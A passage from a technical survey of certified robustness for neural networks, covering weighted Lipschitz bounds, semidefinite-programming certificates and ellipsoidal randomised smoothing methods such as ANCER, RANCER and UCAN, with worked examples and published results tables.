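LipSSM's errors are more than 100 times smaller than LipKernel's in every row. For α = 0.9, its measured Lipschitz constant was 6.0, while the LipKernel networks reached at most 1.8. But LipSSM was slower, taking 3.6 to 5.8 milliseconds per evaluation, compared with 0.42 to 0.47 for LipKernel, and about 100 minutes to train instead of 10.

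Limited memory alone can't explain these errors. For α = 0.1, an input's effect on x_t falls to 0.001 after three steps, so a kernel of length 3 captures almost all of it. LipKernel also did worse with length 11 than with length 7, although the longer kernel should be able to reproduce the shorter one by setting the extra weights to zero. This suggests that LipKernel was trained poorly, and better settings might narrow the gap. The task also favours LipSSM because the target system is itself a small state-space model.

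### The missing tests of Q and R

Pauli et al. and Yoshino et al. prove their guarantees for general Q and R, but every experiment they report uses multiples of the identity. The experiments therefore test the matrices the network learns between its layers, not weights a user chooses for its inputs and outputs. They provide no evidence about whether a well-chosen R improves accuracy or extends certificates in the directions that matter.

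As of December 2026, no published experiments appear to fill this gap, although several papers come close. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) connects a linear system with memory to a 1-Lipschitz network. It proves that the combination can satisfy constraints with general Q, S and R, but derives formulas for the weights only for a scalar bound. *L2RU* (2025) and *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) also let the user set a scalar bound, but for state-space models.

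In *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Luong and Moon (2026) build networks for Q, S and R that the user chooses. But their model of a mass on a spring uses passivity, which sets Q and R to zero and leaves only the cross term S.

Control is an obvious application for weighted bounds, since the states of a physical system often have different units. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) train a network to replace a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. They treat the network's error as a disturbance that the original controller was designed to tolerate. Their analysis uses scalar Lipschitz constants in ordinary p-norms, and they note that the choice of norm can affect how conservative the result is.

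Research on fairness already uses non-trivial input matrices. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, which is a Lipschitz condition once similarity is defined. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) considers distances of the form √((a − b)ᵀS(a − b)), where S plays the role of R, as well as weighted distances that give sensitive features such as race a weight of zero. Two people who differ only in those features then have distance zero and must receive the same output. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) estimates a distance from data and trains networks to be fair under it, but checks fairness empirically instead of guaranteeing it by construction. A directly parameterised network could incorporate a matrix distance through L_R. A weight of zero would also work, since it would remove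 that feature from the first layer.

Erdemir and colleagues' adversarial training with ellipsoids is similar in this respect, since it uses a non-trivial R during training but guarantees no bound.

Because Q and R enter only as fixed linear maps, an experiment with non-trivial matrices would mainly test how well the user had chosen them. Tabular data would suit a first experiment, since the columns often have different units. The comparison should include a scalar-bounded network trained on standardised inputs, which already has a diagonal R in the original units. If a matrix based on measured sensor errors did no better than that network, estimating the matrix would be hard to justify.

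## Ellipsoidal certificates from randomised smoothing

The methods of the last two sections use a network's weights, whereas randomised smoothing needs only its predictions and so can certify a model of any architecture. It also gives a weighted Lipschitz bound. If the added noise is Gaussian with covariance Σ, the averaged classifier satisfies a bound with R = Σ⁻¹, however steep the original network is.

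### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to an input x many times and records f's prediction for each noisy copy. Let g_c(x) be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to class c. The smoothed classifier predicts the class A with the highest probability, p_A. The runner-up has probability p_B.

If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, as in Xin and colleagues' method, the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. The radius depends on f only through p_A and p_B, which is why *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as a black-box method.

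Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the guarantee relies on sampling. A typical procedure uses 100 copies to choose A and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence bound on p_A, then takes p_B to be at most 1 minus that bound. With an allowed failure rate α of 0.001, up to ten certificates in 10,000 may overstate the radius. *LipNeXt* argues that even this failure rate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that a lower one requires many more copies. However, the increase is moderate, since lowering α to one in a million while keeping roughly the same radius takes about two to two and a half times as many copies. The need for thousands of evaluations in the first place is a bigger computational burden.

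Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.81σ.

The guarantee also differs from the deterministic certificates in that it covers the smoothed classifier, not f. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the input. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, evaluated the original method at several noise levels. Accuracy fell from 81.4% at σ = 0.12 to 47.2% at σ = 1, and the share of inputs on which the classifier abstained rose from 3.8% to 29%. The loss can also differ between classes. They cite an experiment in which the same increase in noise cut accuracy on cats from 67% to 22%, while accuracy on ships was still 68%.

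### The weighted Lipschitz property

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, allow the noise to have any covariance matrix Σ. Let h_c = Φ⁻¹(g_c) be the transformed score of class c. They prove that

|h_c(a) − h_c(b)| ≤ √((a − b)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − b)) for all inputs a and b.

The right-hand side is ‖a − b‖_R with R = Σ⁻¹, so each transformed score is (1, Σ⁻¹)-Lipschitz. The proof goes as follows.

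1. Multiply all inputs by Σ^(−1/2). The noise becomes a standard normal vector s, and ‖·‖_R becomes Euclidean length. It remains to show that h_c has a slope of at most 1 in every direction.
2. Let F(z) be 1 if the base classifier assigns z to class c and 0 otherwise. The slope of g_c along a unit vector u is the average of F(x + s)·uᵀs.
3. Suppose g_c(x) = p. Of all base classifiers with this value, the one with the greatest slope predicts c exactly where uᵀs is largest, which means where uᵀs ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p). Its slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density.
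4. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, the slope of h_c along u is therefore at most 1.

The certificate follows immediately. A perturbation δ can lower h_A by at most ‖δ‖_R and raise any rival's score by at most the same amount. The prediction is therefore safe while

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The factor ½ comes from adding the constants of the two scores, as in Leino and colleagues' sum L_i + L_j.

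Suppose the noise has standard deviations 0.5 and 2 in two inputs, so R = diag(4, 0.25). If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.05, the right-hand side is ½(1.28 + 1.64) ≈ 1.46. The certified ellipse reaches 0.73 along the first axis and 2.93 along the second. The perturbation (0.5, 1.5) has weighted length 1.25, so the certificate covers it. It does not cover (1.5, 0.5), which has weighted length 3.01.

The bound is exact for a linear base classifier with two classes. If f predicts A when wᵀx > b, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) = (wᵀx − b)/√(wᵀΣw), which is also the distance from x to the boundary in the norm ‖·‖_R. The ellipsoid therefore touches the boundary for any Σ.

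If the sensor noise is known, a multiple of its covariance is a natural choice of Σ. A larger variance in one direction extends the certified region in that direction but leaves the base classifier with less information from it. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer et al., 2023) discards some directions entirely by projecting inputs to fewer dimensions before adding noise. If the projection is a linear map P, then R = PᵀP/σ², which gives the discarded directions a weight of zero. The resulting certified regions have volumes many orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones. The paper's experiments also show that classifiers without the projection are vulnerable to perturbations that these regions include.

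The same change of coordinates works for other noise distributions. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) prove that if noise s certifies every δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ r, then noise Ss certifies every δ with ‖S⁻¹δ‖_p ≤ r, for any invertible matrix S. (They write Σ for this scale matrix; for Gaussian noise the covariance is SSᵀ.) With Laplace or uniform noise and a diagonal S, this result gives weighted 1-norm certificates.

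### ANCER's search for large ellipsoids

Σ can be any positive definite matrix, but ANCER restricts it to diagonal matrices to save computation. It then looks for the best Σ separately for each input. This requires a way to compare regions of different shapes, and Eiras and colleagues propose two.

One certificate is superior to another if its region strictly contains the other's. This test leaves many pairs unranked. In the example above, a ball of radius 0.73 lies inside the ellipse, but a ball of radius 1.46 neither contains the ellipse nor lies inside it.

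The other comparison uses volume. If the noise has standard deviations σ₁, …, σ_n and the right-hand side of the certificate is r, the ellipsoid has half-lengths rσ₁, …, rσ_n. The proxy radius is their geometric mean,

r·(σ₁σ₂⋯σ_n)^(1/n),

which is the radius of a ball with the same volume. It equals 1.46 in the example, although the largest ball inside the ellipse has a radius of only 0.73. Taking the nth root avoids the enormous volume ratios that came up with the asymmetric boxes.

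ANCER maximises the proxy radius while requiring the ellipsoid to contain the largest ball that isotropic noise (noise with equal variance in all directions) certifies at that input. The algorithm relaxes this problem because it is hard to solve exactly. It starts from the best isotropic σ and takes 100 gradient steps, estimating r from 100 noisy copies of the input at each step. It adds the radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid to the objective and keeps every σᵢ at or above its starting value. The ellipsoid may still not contain the original ball, since r can shrink as the noise grows.

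Eiras and colleagues tested base classifiers from three training methods. The table shows certified accuracy at two Euclidean radii, using the largest ball inside each ellipsoid, along with the average radius and proxy radius. The averages count misclassified inputs as zero. "Isotropic per input" uses a σ chosen separately for each image.

| Dataset and training | Certification | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Average radius | Average proxy radius |
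|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | Fixed σ | 51% | 27% | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| | Isotropic per input | 62% | 39% | 1.117 | 1.117 |
| | ANCER | 77% | 53% | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | Fixed σ | 59% | 37% | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| | Isotropic per input | 66% | 40% | 1.007 | 1.007 |
| | ANCER | 67% | 34% | 1.136 | 1.481 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | Fixed σ | 56% | 41% | 1.098 | 1.098 |
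| | Isotropic per input | 59% | 46% | 1.234 | 1.234 |
| | ANCER | 70% | 62% | 1.810 | 1.981 |

Surprisingly, the ball inside the ellipsoid is often larger than the best isotropic ball. Part of the gain may come from extra optimisation, because ANCER starts from the result of the isotropic search. But on networks trained with MACER, which optimises for large certified radii, ANCER certifies fewer images at radius 1 than the isotropic method.

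A larger proxy radius does not always mean a larger ball. When Eiras and colleagues used uniform noise to certify weighted 1-norms on ImageNet, ANCER raised the average proxy radius from 0.729 to 1.513 but the average radius only from 0.729 to 0.730. ANCER's ellipsoids, like the boxes fitted to a network, may grow in directions where no perturbations occur.

### Why noise that depends on the input is a problem

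When all inputs share one Σ, the certificate at x applies to the same smoothed classifier that will process x + δ. ANCER instead computes a covariance matrix for each input. If an attacker submits x + δ, the system computes a new matrix and predicts with a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate at x does not cover.

To fix this, ANCER stores every certified input with its prediction and region, an approach adapted from earlier work by Alfarra and colleagues. It compares each new input with the stored inputs that have a different prediction. If the new input lies inside one of their regions, the system abstains. If only the regions overlap, it replaces the new region with a ball small enough to avoid the old one.

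Testing whether two ellipsoids overlap is a one-dimensional problem. Each ellipsoid is the set of points where some quadratic expression is at most 1, so any weighted average of the two expressions is also at most 1 at a shared point. If the smallest value of this average over all points exceeds 1 for some choice of weights, the ellipsoids are disjoint.

Memory use and running time grow with the number of stored inputs, and the results depend on the order in which inputs arrive. In the tests, overlaps were rare and the overhead was small. ANCER took 2.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 147 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 1.6 and 109.5 seconds for a fixed σ. Eiras and colleagues recommend the method for offline use, where inference time isn't critical.

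However, rare overlaps among test images are weak evidence of security, because test images are usually far apart, while an attacker's image is close to the original by design. An attacker also has no reason to submit the original image x first. If the system has never processed x, its memory contains no region around x, and the prediction at x + δ is not guaranteed to match the one at x. Even if x is in memory, the attacker may be able to force an abstention.

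The main criticism of input-dependent smoothing comes from Súkeník and colleagues, who call the results of several such methods, including ANCER, invalid. They also argue that the memory repair has serious problems of its own. The ANCER results above use the memory, so the remaining objection is about what the repair guarantees in practice.

They also find that, without a memory, σ could vary very little between inputs in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so Gaussian noise on it has a length of about σ√3072 ≈ 55.4σ, with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ. A base classifier could therefore recognise the noise level from the length alone. Suppose it predicts A unless the noise is shorter than 53. With σ = 1, it predicts A for 99.97% of noisy copies. With σ = 0.95, it does so for only about 30%, although the input hasn't changed.

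This example is artificial, but a black-box certificate must cover every base classifier with the observed probabilities. For p_A = 0.999, no certificate can link two inputs if the smaller σ is less than 0.908 times the larger on MNIST, 0.953 times on CIFAR-10 or 0.994 times on ImageNet. These thresholds assume the inputs are the same point, so the two values must be even closer when the inputs differ. Súkeník and colleagues designed a σ that varies slowly enough, based on the distance to nearby training images. It improved certified accuracy at low noise levels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but generally reduced it at higher ones.

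### Noise that stays constant nearby

These limits don't apply if the noise is identical throughout the certified region. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, enforce this without a memory. One smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, and a second uses that σ to classify the image. The first classifier's choice of σ can't change within its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and by a union bound, the overall failure probability is at most the sum of theirs.

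The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet when σ can be 0.5 or 1. Multiscale is an earlier method that uses the largest σ that can certify the input. The fixed-σ rows use an off-the-shelf classifier, while the last two rows include fine-tuning.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
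| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The dual method beats Multiscale at the three middle radii, but a fixed σ of 0.5 does slightly better than the dual method at every radius up to 1.5. With that fixed σ, sampling 10,000 copies limits the certified radius to about 1.6, whereas the dual method also covers larger radii with one system. On CIFAR-10, certification takes 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

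All the noise here is isotropic, but the argument extends to ellipsoids. If the first classifier selects the same Σ throughout a region, and the second classifier certifies an ellipsoid for that Σ, then the prediction is constant where the region and the ellipsoid overlap. A long ellipsoid therefore helps only if the selected Σ stays constant along its longest axes, so the first classifier would need a lot of noise in those directions too.

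### Rotated ellipsoids

The axes of ANCER's ellipsoids are parallel to the input coordinate axes, so rotating the data can change the result. *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification* (Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon, 2022) removes this restriction by optimising over all covariance matrices for each input. For a CIFAR-10 image, such a matrix has 4.7 million free entries.

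*RANCER* (Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) uses the eigenvectors of the loss's Hessian at x (its matrix of second derivatives) as the axes of the ellipsoid and optimises only the variances along them, which requires less computation. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 43% for ANCER to 48%, and the average proxy radius rose from 0.72 to 0.80. But 43% is far below the 67% to 77% that Eiras and colleagues reported for ANCER at the same radius, so it isn't clear that rotation would help a stronger base classifier.

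RANCER took 19.1 seconds per image, about 2.5 times as long as ANCER. It also needs the memory repair, which now requires a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix of axes for each stored CIFAR-10 image, or about 38 megabytes in single precision.

### UCAN and the soundness of its results

Hong and colleagues' method, UCAN, reports by far the highest figures. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2.25, it certifies 65% of images, compared with 23% for the best earlier method in their table. On ImageNet at radius 3.5, it certifies 38%, against 19%. (Their CIFAR-10 table understates ANCER by quoting its results for MACER training, such as 34% at radius 1 instead of 53%.)

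These results come from a neural network that generates the mean and variances of the noise from each image. Hong and colleagues argue that this is sound without a memory because the noise depends only on the clean input x and stays the same for every perturbed version. But a deployed system receives only x + δ, and their own prediction algorithm generates the noise from whatever input it receives. The certificate therefore applies to a classifier that can't be run on an attacked image, because its noise has to be generated from x.

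The generated mean makes this worse. Suppose the generator adds a strong dog-like pattern to every noisy copy of a dog image. The base classifier then predicts "dog" almost every time, even with very large noise, and the formula returns a large certified region. A small perturbation could still make the generator add a cat-like pattern instead. Hong and colleagues observe that their generator produces large means to compensate for high variances. The figures for this version are therefore not valid robustness guarantees for the deployed system.

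A mean that is the same for all inputs does not cause this problem, since it only shifts the base classifier's inputs by a constant. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proves a certificate for this kind of noise with a diagonal covariance matrix.

UCAN also has two versions with fixed noise, which are sound. One uses a preset pattern with less noise at the centre of the image, and the other learns a single pattern for the whole dataset. Measured by Euclidean radius, the preset pattern raised certified accuracy only slightly on MNIST and lowered it on CIFAR-10. The learned pattern improved it modestly by that measure and much more by proxy radius, as one would expect, since a single ellipsoid gains volume by extending in directions to which the classifier is less sensitive.

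Sound ellipsoidal smoothing therefore currently uses either the same Σ for every input or a memory with the weaknesses described above. Nobody appears to have published a method that picks a separate ellipsoid for each input and remains sound without a memory. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) studies a related problem, in which smoothing rejects noisy copies outside an allowed set and the probability of acceptance changes with the input.

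## Weighted bounds and scalar constants compared

Every weighted bound implies a scalar one and vice versa, but the converted bound is usually looser. How much looser depends on how unequal the weights are and on whether the network is most sensitive in the directions where perturbations are largest.

### Converting one bound into the other

Let λ_max(M) and λ_min(M) be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M. Since vᵀMv always lies between λ_min(M)‖v‖² and λ_max(M)‖v‖², a (Q, R)-Lipschitz network satisfies

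√λ_min(Q) · ‖Δy‖ ≤ ‖Δy‖_Q ≤ ‖Δu‖_R ≤ √λ_max(R) · ‖Δu‖.

Its scalar Lipschitz constant is therefore at most √(λ_max(R)/λ_min(Q)). When there is one output, Q = 1, and R = LᵀL, this bound is the largest singular value of L. Hokanson and Constantine use this conversion for their Lipschitz matrix.

In the other direction, a network with scalar constant ρ is (Q, c²R)-Lipschitz with

c = ρ√(λ_max(Q)/λ_min(R)).

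Converting a weighted bound to a scalar one and back multiplies it by √(κ(Q)κ(R)), where the condition number κ(M) is λ_max(M)/λ_min(M). For the sensors with tolerances of 2 K and 500 Pa, √κ(R) is 250. For the car outputs with tolerances of 0.5 degrees and 2 K, √κ(Q) is 4. For a network with those inputs and outputs, the resulting bound would be 1,000 times looser than the original.

### How much a fixed ellipsoid can gain

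Let Q = I, and let the perturbations δ fill the ellipsoid δᵀRδ ≤ 1, whose shortest and longest semi-axes have lengths s_min and s_max. As in Gupta and colleagues' partial constants, let θ be the smallest number for which ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ θ‖a − b‖_R for all inputs a and b. The exact weighted bound on the output change is then θ. The scalar constant ρ alone gives a bound of ρ·s_max, because the longest perturbation has length s_max.

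The weighted bound is better by a factor between 1 and s_max/s_min:

1. Every δ satisfies ‖δ‖ ≤ s_max‖δ‖_R. The output change is therefore at most ρ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ·s_max‖δ‖_R, which means θ ≤ ρ·s_max.
2. Every δ also satisfies ‖δ‖_R ≤ ‖δ‖/s_min. The output change is therefore at most θ‖δ‖/s_min, which means ρ ≤ θ/s_min.
3. Together these give 1 ≤ ρ·s_max/θ ≤ s_max/s_min.

The linear map f(x) = diag(3, 0.3)x attains both extremes. Its scalar constant is 3. For an ellipse with half-lengths of 0.1 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the scalar bound is 3·1 = 3, while the weighted bound is the spectral norm of diag(3·0.1, 0.3·1), which is 0.3. With the half-lengths swapped, the weighted bound is the spectral norm of diag(3, 0.03), so both bounds are 3. The table also shows intermediate cases, in which the first ellipse is rotated toward the second.

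| Rotation of the ellipse | Scalar bound | Weighted bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 0.30 | 10 |
| 10° | 3 | 0.65 | 4.6 |
| 45° | 3 | 2.14 | 1.4 |
| 90° (half-lengths swapped) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A rotation of only 10 degrees removes more than half of the advantage. A large gain therefore requires both a long, thin ellipsoid and a network that is insensitive along the ellipsoid's long axes.

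The difference can decide whether a certificate exists. If the two outputs are class scores, the input (1, 0) has a margin of 3. The scalar certificate fails to cover the unrotated ellipse because it requires a margin above √2·3 ≈ 4.24. The weighted certificate succeeds because it requires a margin above only √2·0.3 ≈ 0.42.

The same gap appears in the product of spectral norms. Alsmeier and colleagues note that a fixed linear scaling at either end of a network can contribute its own norm as an extra factor or be merged into the neighbouring weight matrix, and they call the two options equivalent. Both give valid bounds, but the merged bound is never looser, because ‖WS‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖S‖. In the example, the separate factors give 3·1 = 3 and the merged matrix gives 0.3.

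### The computed bounds

The result above concerns exact constants, which are infeasible to compute for most networks. It also holds for the bounds that can be proved with semidefinite programming.

Suppose the scalar SDP proves a bound ρ̂, so that the LMI holds for R = ρ̂²I and some multipliers Λ. At any depth, the input matrix R appears in only one block of the LMI. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* writes the squared constant as a separate term in the input block, which makes this easy to see. Replacing R with any R′ ⪰ R therefore adds R′ − R to that block and changes nothing else. The sum of two positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite, so the same multipliers also prove the bound for R′.

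For the ellipsoid δᵀRδ ≤ 1, the first step of the earlier proof gives I ⪯ s_max²R. Hence ρ̂²I ⪯ (ρ̂·s_max)²R, so the LMI also holds with (ρ̂·s_max)²R. The weighted SDP minimizes θ̂ subject to the LMI holding with θ̂²R, so θ̂ ≤ ρ̂·s_max. As before, the reverse argument limits its advantage to a factor of s_max/s_min.

If the SDP also chooses the shape of R, the weighted bound is guaranteed to be no worse than the scalar one only in the quantity the SDP minimises. For the two-neuron network from the earlier examples, the largest-area R gave a bound of 4.24 along the first axis, slightly above the scalar SDP's 4.12. Adding the constraint R ⪯ ρ̂²I prevents the weighted bound from exceeding the scalar one in any direction, and the problem always has a solution because R = ρ̂²I is still feasible.

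The guarantee needs a separate check for each fast solver. It holds for ECLipsE-Fast, because a larger starting matrix gives a smaller σ and a larger X_k at every layer. It may not hold for solvers that compute their multipliers in other ways. A safe alternative is to apply the backward recursion described with those solvers to the multipliers from the scalar run. Since ρ̂²I is valid for the same multipliers, the resulting R is at least as tight as ρ̂²I in every direction.

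### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to compare the certified weighted and scalar bounds for the same trained network and realistic perturbation ellipsoid. Three related comparisons give some idea of what to expect.

The most direct comparison uses engineering formulas instead of neural networks. Hokanson and Constantine estimated a scalar constant and a Lipschitz matrix L for several functions, with every input scaled to [−1, 1]. The last column below divides the scalar constant by the geometric mean of L's singular values, a mean computed from the volumes they report. This ratio measures how much tighter the matrix bound is on average across its axes.

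| Function | Inputs | Scalar constant | Singular values of L (largest, smallest) | Average tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 6 | 0.54 | 0.58, 0.0014 | 7 |
| Piston | 7 | 1.0 | 1.0, 0.0026 | 13 |
| Wing weight | 10 | 0.38 | 0.41, 0.0043 | 7 |

These functions are far more sensitive in some directions than in others, even after scaling, so the gain could be large. But these are estimates from 1,024 sampled gradients, not proofs. Each L also reflects the function's own sensitivity, so the gain for a particular set of perturbations could be much smaller.

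The second comparison uses certified bounds for neural networks, but with weighted 1-norms. Badings and colleagues timed their search for a safety proof with ordinary and with tighter Lipschitz constants, and changed nothing else in the method. The table gives average times for a required success probability of 99%.

| Task | Ordinary constants | Tighter constants |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 52 s | 52 s |
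| Linear system, harder layout | 668 s | 110 s |
| Pendulum | 216 s | 85 s |
| Collision avoidance | 147 s | 94 s |
| Triple integrator | 1,130 s | 522 s |
| Planar robot | failed | 294 s |

"Failed" means that at least three of ten runs exceeded 30 minutes. The tighter constants help on all but the easiest task, but only part of the improvement comes from the weights. The rest comes from the splitting of each ReLU described earlier, which by itself improves the bound for the small example network as much as the weights do. Because the output weights are all 1 and the final constant applies to the ordinary 1-norm, the experiment shows the value of weights inside a network more than at its ends.

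In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of internal weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged but changes the product of spectral norms. On a three-layer network for handwritten digits, optimising these factors lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Diagonal weights between the layers therefore account for 54% of ECLipsE's improvement and take about a tenth of the time to optimise.

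The same paper also tests non-trivial weights at the input and output by training autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Each network has the form x ↦ Uf(U⁻¹x), where f is 1-Lipschitz and U is a matrix learned in training, so it is (Q, R)-Lipschitz with Q = R = (UUᵀ)⁻¹. Kuang and colleagues' design, which uses cosine and sine activations, had reconstruction errors 12–24% lower than principal component analysis, the best linear method. Learning U is probably not the main reason, because seven other designs also learned their own U and none beat principal component analysis by more than 1%. The experiment did not include a run with U fixed at the identity, so the effect of the weights remains unknown.

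### Why standard benchmarks cannot show an advantage

Input weights can't improve certified accuracy within a Euclidean ball, which is what standard benchmarks measure. With Q = I, a weighted bound limits the output change over a ball of radius ε to √λ_max(R)·ε. By the conversion formula, √λ_max(R) is at least ρ, so the exact scalar constant gives a bound at least as tight. The scalar SDP bound is likewise at least as tight as the weighted one, because an LMI that holds for R also holds for the larger matrix λ_max(R)·I.

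Building the weights into a network doesn't avoid this. If R ⪯ ρ²I, every (I, R)-Lipschitz network also has a scalar constant of at most ρ, so specifying R only narrows the choice of networks. That could still improve accuracy on new data, as other restrictions sometimes do, but it can't make the certificate larger than the scalar bound allows. The experiments with *LipKernel* and LipSSM set both end matrices to multiples of the identity, so they could not have shown a benefit from end weights.

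Output weights are a partial exception. A Euclidean benchmark still depends on differences between class scores, so a Q based on pairs of classes can certify more than the factor √2 does, as the pairwise constants show. But a Q that expresses which outputs matter most has no advantage on the benchmark for doing so, because every mistake counts equally.

A fair test would use measured errors to fix an ellipsoid in advance, then report the share of inputs certified throughout it. The scalar baseline should include standardised inputs, as in the training experiment suggested earlier.

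### What the extra freedom costs

The scalar constant's main advantage is that it requires little information. In *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Neural Optimal Control*, Strong, Surya and colleagues (2026) control systems whose equations are unknown. Their basic method needs only recorded data and two Lipschitz constants, one for the system's state and one for the control input. They argue that these constants are much easier to obtain than a model of the system. In an appendix, they compare a single constant with separate constants for inputs or outputs and with a full matrix of sensitivities. The matrix gives the tightest bounds, but someone has to supply and justify every entry.

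For n inputs, a symmetric R has n(n + 1)/2 free entries, which is 3 for two sensors and 307,720 for a 28 × 28 image. A diagonal R reduces the image's total to 784, and a user can reduce it further by giving related inputs the same weight. The amount of computation follows a similar pattern. If the shape of R is fixed, the SDP has one unknown scale factor, as in the scalar case, and the only extra work is to rescale the first and last layers. If R is found by solving the SDP, every free entry is another unknown.

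Weighted results are also harder to compare. Euclidean constants of 2 and 3 on the same data can be ranked directly, but two matrices may each be smaller in some directions. The volume and superset comparisons used in the work on ellipsoidal smoothing only partly solve this problem. Learned norms also make it harder to compare constants across networks. Each of Kuang and colleagues' autoencoders has a constant of at most 1 in its own norm, but the conversion formula only limits its Euclidean constant to √κ(R), which varies between networks.

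Scalar constants are easy to combine across modules. According to Luo and colleagues, they multiply when one function feeds another and add when the outputs are summed, and their squares add when two modules share an input and their outputs are stacked into one vector. Weighted bounds have similar rules, but the matrices have to match. Suppose the first module is (X₁, R)-Lipschitz and the second is (Q, X₂)-Lipschitz. The combination is (Q, c²R)-Lipschitz for any c with X₂ ⪯ c²X₁. If X₁ = X₂, then c = 1 and the bound does not loosen. If one supplier certified X₁ = diag(100, 1) and another X₂ = diag(1, 100), then c = 10, which is no better than using scalar constants at the interface. Teams that certify modules separately should therefore agree on the matrix between them first. Stacked outputs are simpler because the two input matrices add.

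R can also be chosen after seeing the results. This doesn't invalidate the proof, because the bound holds for any R the LMI accepts, but it can make the result misleading. For the map diag(3, 0.3), a search over ellipses with half-lengths 0.1 and 1 would find the one with a bound of 0.3. Reporting only that number would hide that the same ellipse, turned by 90 degrees, has a bound of 3.

The problem is worse when the bound itself comes from data. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) studies functions known only from old measurements and gives each input its own Lipschitz constant. Among the constants consistent with the measurements, the user can pick those that give the tightest error estimate, but more data might rule them out. The paper suggests testing how strongly the result depends on each constant and studying the influential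 ones more closely. The same test is useful for R. If halving one tolerance barely changes the certificate, a rough estimate of that tolerance is enough.

Fixing R before certification, or choosing it on separate data, removes most of the temptation to tune it for a better result. Reporting the scalar bound alongside the weighted one shows how much of the result depends on the weights.

### Other routes to tighter certificates

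Besides using weights, one can improve on a loose scalar bound by training the network so that even the bound that needs the least computation is tight. In Kuang and colleagues' design, each neuron outputs both the cosine and the sine of its input. The squares of their derivatives always add up to 1, so the activation never flattens out, which would leave a gap between the product bound and the true slope. Training also penalises the product bound directly. On handwritten digits, this gave a lower training loss than Sandwich and three other certified designs at seven of ten Lipschitz bounds between 10 and 100, but test accuracy hardly differed, ranging from 98.05% to 98.79% across all methods and bounds.

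Local constants and weights address different weaknesses, and they work well together. An example is the earlier two-neuron ReLU network with zero biases, at the input (2, 1), with a perturbation ellipse of half-lengths 0.1 and 0.5. The first neuron stays on and the second stays off throughout the ellipse, so the network equals 4x₁ − x₂ there. The table gives the exact version of each bound on the output change.

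| | Scalar | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 2.06 | 1.02 |
| Local | 2.06 | 0.64 |

The largest actual change is 0.64. Computing the scalar constant locally doesn't lower it here, because the local slope is the steepest in the network. The global weighted bound is too high because it allows for an on/off pattern that doesn't occur near this input.

Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local can compute such local bounds for deep networks. It can also bound selected outputs separately and enclose the set of outputs the network can reach from a region. Separate bounds are useful when the outputs are different physical quantities, and they don't require a choice of Q. The benefit of local bounds depends on the size of the region. Kuang and colleagues point out that local constants can be computed efficiently to any accuracy when the radius is small enough, but that methods based on neuron ranges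 become uninformative over large regions.

Direct verifiers skip Lipschitz constants altogether and bound the outputs over a given set of inputs. The simplest method, interval propagation, computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. It uses the biases and the actual activation values, which slope-based bounds ignore. Kuang and colleagues give the example

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

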